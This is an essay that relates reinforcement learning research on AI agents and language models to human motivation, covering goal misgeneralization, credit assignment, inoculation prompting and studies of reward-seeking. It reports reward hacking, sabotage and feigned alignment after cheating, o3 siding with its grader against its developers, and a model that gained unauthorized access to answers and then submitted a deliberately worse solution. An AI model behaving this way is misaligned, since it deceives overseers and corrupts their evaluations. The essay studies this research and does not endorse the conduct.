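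A few exceptions in training can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere. But an agent that looked for cheese in a maze kept heading for the usual corner unless the cheese had appeared across a fairly large area in training.

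Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, rare exceptions can separate the values of two features that usually occur together. Suppose the friend and the dog have each settled at a value of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2, and on one visit in fifty only the dog is at home and there is no reward. That visit lowers the dog's value by a fifth. The ordinary visits that follow restore the lost total but split it equally between friend and dog, so the dog ends up with 90% of its value before the exception. After 20 exceptions, or 1,000 visits, the dog's value is 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.06, and the friend's is about 0.94. A small child who gets food, comfort and company from the same two people may have very few exceptions to learn from.

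The CoinRun network also had two parts that learned different things: a policy, which picked the moves, and a set of value estimates, which guided the policy's training. The estimates were highest at the end of the level and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the estimates peaked just before the wall, yet the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the agent wasn't heading for the place with the highest estimate. Similarly, a teacher might keep accepting promotions even though she values classroom teaching more than any job she has had since.

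### Keys that had stopped being useful

Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents seemed to turn a means into an end. It moved around a maze with keys and locked chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which were the ones it was already carrying.

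The agent chased its own inventory, so it was plainly not working out how to open a chest. But the experiment is weaker evidence for the third link of the account than it seems, because the agent had no chance to learn from the test mazes. Balleine's rats, when full, also kept pressing the lever until they had a chance to learn that they no longer wanted the pellets. If training had continued in mazes with surplus keys, the agent might also have stopped pursuing them.

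### A network that followed the cheese or the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Alexander Turner, studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*). During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network went to it in some mazes and towards the corner in others.

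The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner divided. Always guessing "cheese" would have predicted the agent's choice correctly 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used only three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes more than a third of the errors. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The shorter it was, the more likely the agent was to choose the cheese, even after the researchers accounted for how far the agent would have to walk.

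Shard theory would predict this behavior, which resembles that of the passer-by who rescues the child in the pond but not the child far away. But a network whose only goal was the cheese would also behave this way if it often failed to detect distant cheese and went to the corner by default.

Evidence from inside the network helps a little. About halfway through, the network's activity consists of 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 channels, the numbers were high at the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. The researchers could often send the agent to a chosen spot by changing just one of the 32,768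 numbers. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must also have tracked it in other ways.

They also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese and calculated the difference. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made it head for the cheese much less often. Adding a pattern calculated in a similar way made it head for the corner more often. Each change kept its effect when they applied both at once, which suggests that the cheese and the corner influence the network at least partly separately.

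However, Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Any agent that wants cheese will go to the wrong place if it is made to see cheese there, so these edits may have changed what the network perceived without changing its motives. The study does show that a simple reward for one object can produce a network whose choices depend on context in ways nobody designed. It can't show that the brain's motives divide this way, and its supervisor helped propose that they do.

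### One score for a whole answer

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. These neural networks first learn to predict text, which gives them a great deal of knowledge, and developers then train them further with rewards. A model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a grader usually scores only the finished answer.

One common method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward. (Many versions also divide this by how much the rewards vary.) Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25. Each token in the correct answer gets a credit of 0.75, including tokens in mistaken steps that the model later corrected. Each token in the three wrong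 answers gets −0.25, including tokens in sensible steps.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes giving every token the same credit as a crude approximation that works for shorter answers. Over many attempts, much of the misplaced credit should cancel out, since a pointless phrase turns up in wrong answers about as often as in right ones. But DeepSeek-R1 averaged around 23,000 tokens on a set of competition problems, and models that browse the web or write software may take a hundred turns and produce several hundred thousand tokens before they get a score. If the attempt fails, one bad decision on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of good ones after it. The same problem arises in Minsky's example of a chess player making a million decisions.

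Researchers have tried several ways of placing credit more precisely:

- They can stop partway through an answer and have the model finish it many times. If it succeeds on 3 of 10 attempts from just before a step and on 8 of 10 from just after, the step deserves a credit of about 0.5.
- They can train a second model to grade each step of the reasoning.
- They can compare different actions that a model took from the same situation, when that situation comes up in more than one attempt. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes a method of this kind, but points out that it still treats all the tokens within a step alike.
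- They can give tokens eligibility traces, as in a variant of GRPO that *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) mentions.

*How Much, Then Where* (2026) divides credit assignment into deciding how much credit an action deserves and how to spread that credit over the action's tokens. Handling these steps carelessly can distort both. For example, if each token counts equally in the update, a longer action can affect training more than a shorter one with the same credit.

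In an example from *VETTA* (2026), a model in a simulated house had to look at a book under a desk lamp. It went to the desk, picked up the book and switched on the lamp. The method gave these three turns credits of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875, then adjusted the credit for individual words. It raised the credit for "desklamp" in the last action by 0.421, to 2.296, and lowered the credit for "from" in the second action by 0.695. The model therefore learned more from the word that named the right object than from the grammar around it.

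Assigning credit more precisely doesn't necessarily make it correct. Zhang proves that a record of what happened may not even show whether an action deserves positive or negative credit. Suppose a visitor happens to bring wine on exactly the evenings when her friend is tired, without knowing it, and every evening goes well. Perhaps the wine made the tired evenings go well and would have done no harm on the others. Or perhaps the tired evenings would have gone well anyway and wine would have spoiled the others. Her memories would be the same in both cases. To find out, she would have to change when she brings the wine. A researcher working with a language model can go further by restoring the exact situation and trying a different action, but a person can't do that with an evening.

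### Does reward strengthen the reasons behind an act?

The account's second link concerns thoughts as well as actions. Researchers cannot read a rat's thoughts before it presses a lever, but many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can at least check whether training on good answers also changes that reasoning.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, gave the model GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. The model could pass that test only by cheating, by writing a program that gave the wrong answer for that particular input. Finding a trick that earns a high score without doing the job properly is called *reward hacking*. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time.

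The researchers then had the model produce up to ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked them with another model and by hand. They trained the model on the 146 answers that remained. In one version of the training they kept the original instruction, and the model cheated less afterwards. In the other they removed it, and the model cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind, although every answer it had learned from was honest.

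The reasoning that came before the honest answers seems to explain this. In half of the examples the model mentioned the tests, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that one of them was wrong. In one example it considered adding a special case to get around the faulty tests, then decided to write the correct program first. Training strengthened this reasoning along with the answer. With the instruction removed, the model learned to think about passing tests even when nobody had asked it to. Something similar could happen to a child who considers whether a lie would work, tells the truth and is praised for it.

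Turner regards this as a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and says the view helped him predict the result. A commenter objected that the experiment tests something narrower. The model's reasoning was part of the text it learned to reproduce, so training obviously made such reasoning more likely. But training may not have strengthened the hidden activity that originally produced the text, because an update makes the same words more likely through whatever change is easiest, and that change may strengthen different activity. The objection is fair and resembles the correction Turner made to his own essay in 2022.

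The obvious next experiment is to train on the answers without the reasoning, which Azarbal agreed would be informative. If the model still cheated more, the honest programs themselves must have contained some trace of the instruction. The team did test whether the examples affected other models. GPT-4o cheated more after the same training. GPT-4.1, which already cheated a lot, cheated less, though still more than after training that kept the instruction. In a learner that already cheats often, honest answers may therefore have more effect than the dubious reasoning that precedes them.

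This experiment also had no explicit reward signal, since the model only learned to imitate selected answers. This training is close to giving a reward of 1 for honesty and 0 for cheating, but it isn't the trial and error that a child or an animal goes through.

### The same act under a different description

Removing an instruction made training worse in the experiment with faulty tests, but adding one can improve it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers in Spanish and capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. When they began each training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and left it out after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model tended to keep the Spanish but not the capitals.

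Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change the model's general habits. This is much like blocking, because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish and leaves the model little to learn about speaking it in general.

The method also works on broader traits. Models that learn one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, sometimes behave worse in general and express hostility to people. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this by putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples. A longer instruction telling the model that its code often had subtle errors also worked, but a closely matched one that didn't mention errors did not, so the effect depended on the instruction's meaning.

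Their experiments used imitation, but others have found similar effects with reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models on number puzzles, with an instruction that pointed to a way of tampering with the test. Reward led the models to cheat almost every time during training, but they almost never cheated without the instruction.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a related study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025. The researchers taught a model about some ways of cheating and then trained it on real programming tasks where these would work. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage, although the training had not rewarded these other behaviors. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it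 still learned to cheat, but its other behavior mostly stayed normal.

In that study, the act and the reward were the same in both cases, and only the meaning of the act in its setting differed. Similarly, a poker player who wins by bluffing her friends doesn't usually become more deceitful at work, while someone who gets away with fraud might. If reward acted only on outward behaviour, both people should learn much the same thing from it. This supports the complaint that shard theory neglects top-down influences on learning, since how a learner understands a situation seems to change the effect of the reward.

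This is weaker evidence that reward strengthens a person's *reasons*. Reward might instead strengthen an act together with its context, as when a rat learns to press a lever only when a light is on. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation in roughly this way, as moving the triggers for bad behaviour out of ordinary situations. But this doesn't easily explain why the cheating model's behaviour spread as far as sabotage, which has little in common with cheating on a test except what both suggest about whoever does them.

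The effect also has limits. Tan and colleagues could bring the bad conduct back with seemingly harmless instructions, such as "You write secure code". *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model beforehand on artificial documents doesn't inoculate it against the spread of misconduct from reward hacking. To change what a model learns from reward, an interpretation may need to be active when the model acts, and having read about it earlier may not be enough.

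### Models that pursue the score

Turner argued in 2022 that learners trained by reward will mostly come to want things in the world rather than reward itself. Few systems could be used to test this claim at the time. Some models have since learned what a grader is, and some of these act on that information.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that pursues the task and one that pursues the score act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so good behaviour can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of artificial documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded honesty, and the other that it rewarded finishing the task by any means.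 In each set, the company's leadership preferred the opposite. The researchers used documents because a model given these preferences in an instruction might have disbelieved them or recognized a test.

Researchers gave two versions of OpenAI's o3 a task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The versions came from two stages of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

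| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version did what it believed the grader wanted, against its developers' stated wishes. Across 14 programming tests, its tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, by amounts that varied between tests. Its tendency to side with users over developers, or the reverse, changed much less, so it hadn't just become more obedient to everyone. Another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points before training in reward hacking and by 86 points afterwards.

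These results are strong, but they come from unfinished versions of a model, and the artificial documents had side effects. In the early version, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often than before, probably because all their discussion of honesty made it more honest.

Højmark and colleagues selected several examples to illustrate reward-seeking. In one, o3 gave an even number to a user who had asked for an odd one, because a note revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers. In another, a model sided with users because it thought the graders would reward this, which shows how a reward-seeker can pass a test for reward-seeking. They also cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

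*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives models a request from someone who claims to be a grader, then has a second model read their private reasoning. The second model records separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader, offers the grader's wishes as a reason to comply, or suspects a trick, because a model can mention its grader without acting for the grader's sake.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains why several motives could survive the same training. According to the paper, training favours patterns of thought that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns strengthened. A wish for reward does this, and so does a set of narrow habits that each earn reward in their own situation. So does a wish for something unrelated, if the AI behaves well to keep its influence until later. All three can score equally well, so you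 can't tell from the score which one an AI has, just as you couldn't tell from the training score whether the agent in the coin experiment was seeking the coin or the end of the level.

Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval as an end from one that pursues it as a means, but say that both would respond in the same way to the documents used in the experiment. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement can make a model pursue the score, but not whether the model pursues it as an end.

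This is still a serious exception to Turner's argument, which depends on what the learner is thinking about when reward arrives. A language model can think about its grader from the start of reinforcement learning, because the text it was pretrained on described graders. Following the grader is also rewarded in every task, while a liking for one kind of task is rewarded only in tasks of that kind, so more reinforcement should favour following the grader.

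The closest human parallel to this behaviour is the wish for approval, which people clearly have, rather than wireheading. The grader and its score are outside the model, as teachers and their praise are outside a child. A child who has met enough teachers may learn to find out what each one likes and supply it, and many adults seem to approach their employers in this way. The results are much weaker evidence about whether anyone wants the signal inside their own head.

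### How the agents differ from people

The source of the reward is one of the larger differences between artificial agents and people. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), researchers trained small models to answer factual questions with different graders, including an answer key, several other language models and the student model's own vote. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering earned more on average than "I don't know" only if the model was right more than half the time. An engineer can swap one grader for another in an afternoon, whereas people are born with their reward circuits. On Byrnes's account, those circuits also respond to what the person is thinking.

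| | Artificial agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first reward | Game agents know nothing. Language models have already read about praise, cheating and graders | Infants have inborn circuits and little knowledge, and they learn about the world while rewards arrive |
| When learning stops | Usually when training ends, so tests measure a fixed network | It continues throughout life |
| Who computes the reward | A program, another model or a human rater, outside the network | Circuits inside the brain that sense the body and the outside world |
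| The grain of credit | Often one score for thousands of tokens, though newer methods divide it | Dopamine acts on recently active connections within about two seconds, and inborn biases favour some causes |
| The body | None, so the same result usually earns the same reward | Hunger, thirst and tiredness change what is rewarding from hour to hour |

Reward can't separate things that have always occurred together. This conclusion carries over to brains most safely because it doesn't depend on how a network works. The maze network shows only that one simple reward doesn't have to produce one simple goal, and a brain might divide its motives differently from the network.

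Context probably also affects what reward teaches older children and adults, who can understand an instruction or the rules of a game. It may not do so for infants, because inoculation relies on knowledge that the models gained from reading. For the same reason, the amount of reward-seeking in o3 is weak evidence of how common it should be in people, who start receiving rewards long before they can think about where the rewards come from.

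The experiments are least informative about how long motives last. A network keeps collecting useless keys partly because it has stopped learning, which people don't do. A fairer test would be to remove the original reward, let the network keep learning and see which of its habits survive. The agent would need enough foresight to avoid experiences that would change it, since shard theory predicts that motives persist through such avoidance. It would also need to be able to reflect on its own motives, as people do. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* names this ability as the most important thing the selection model leaves out.
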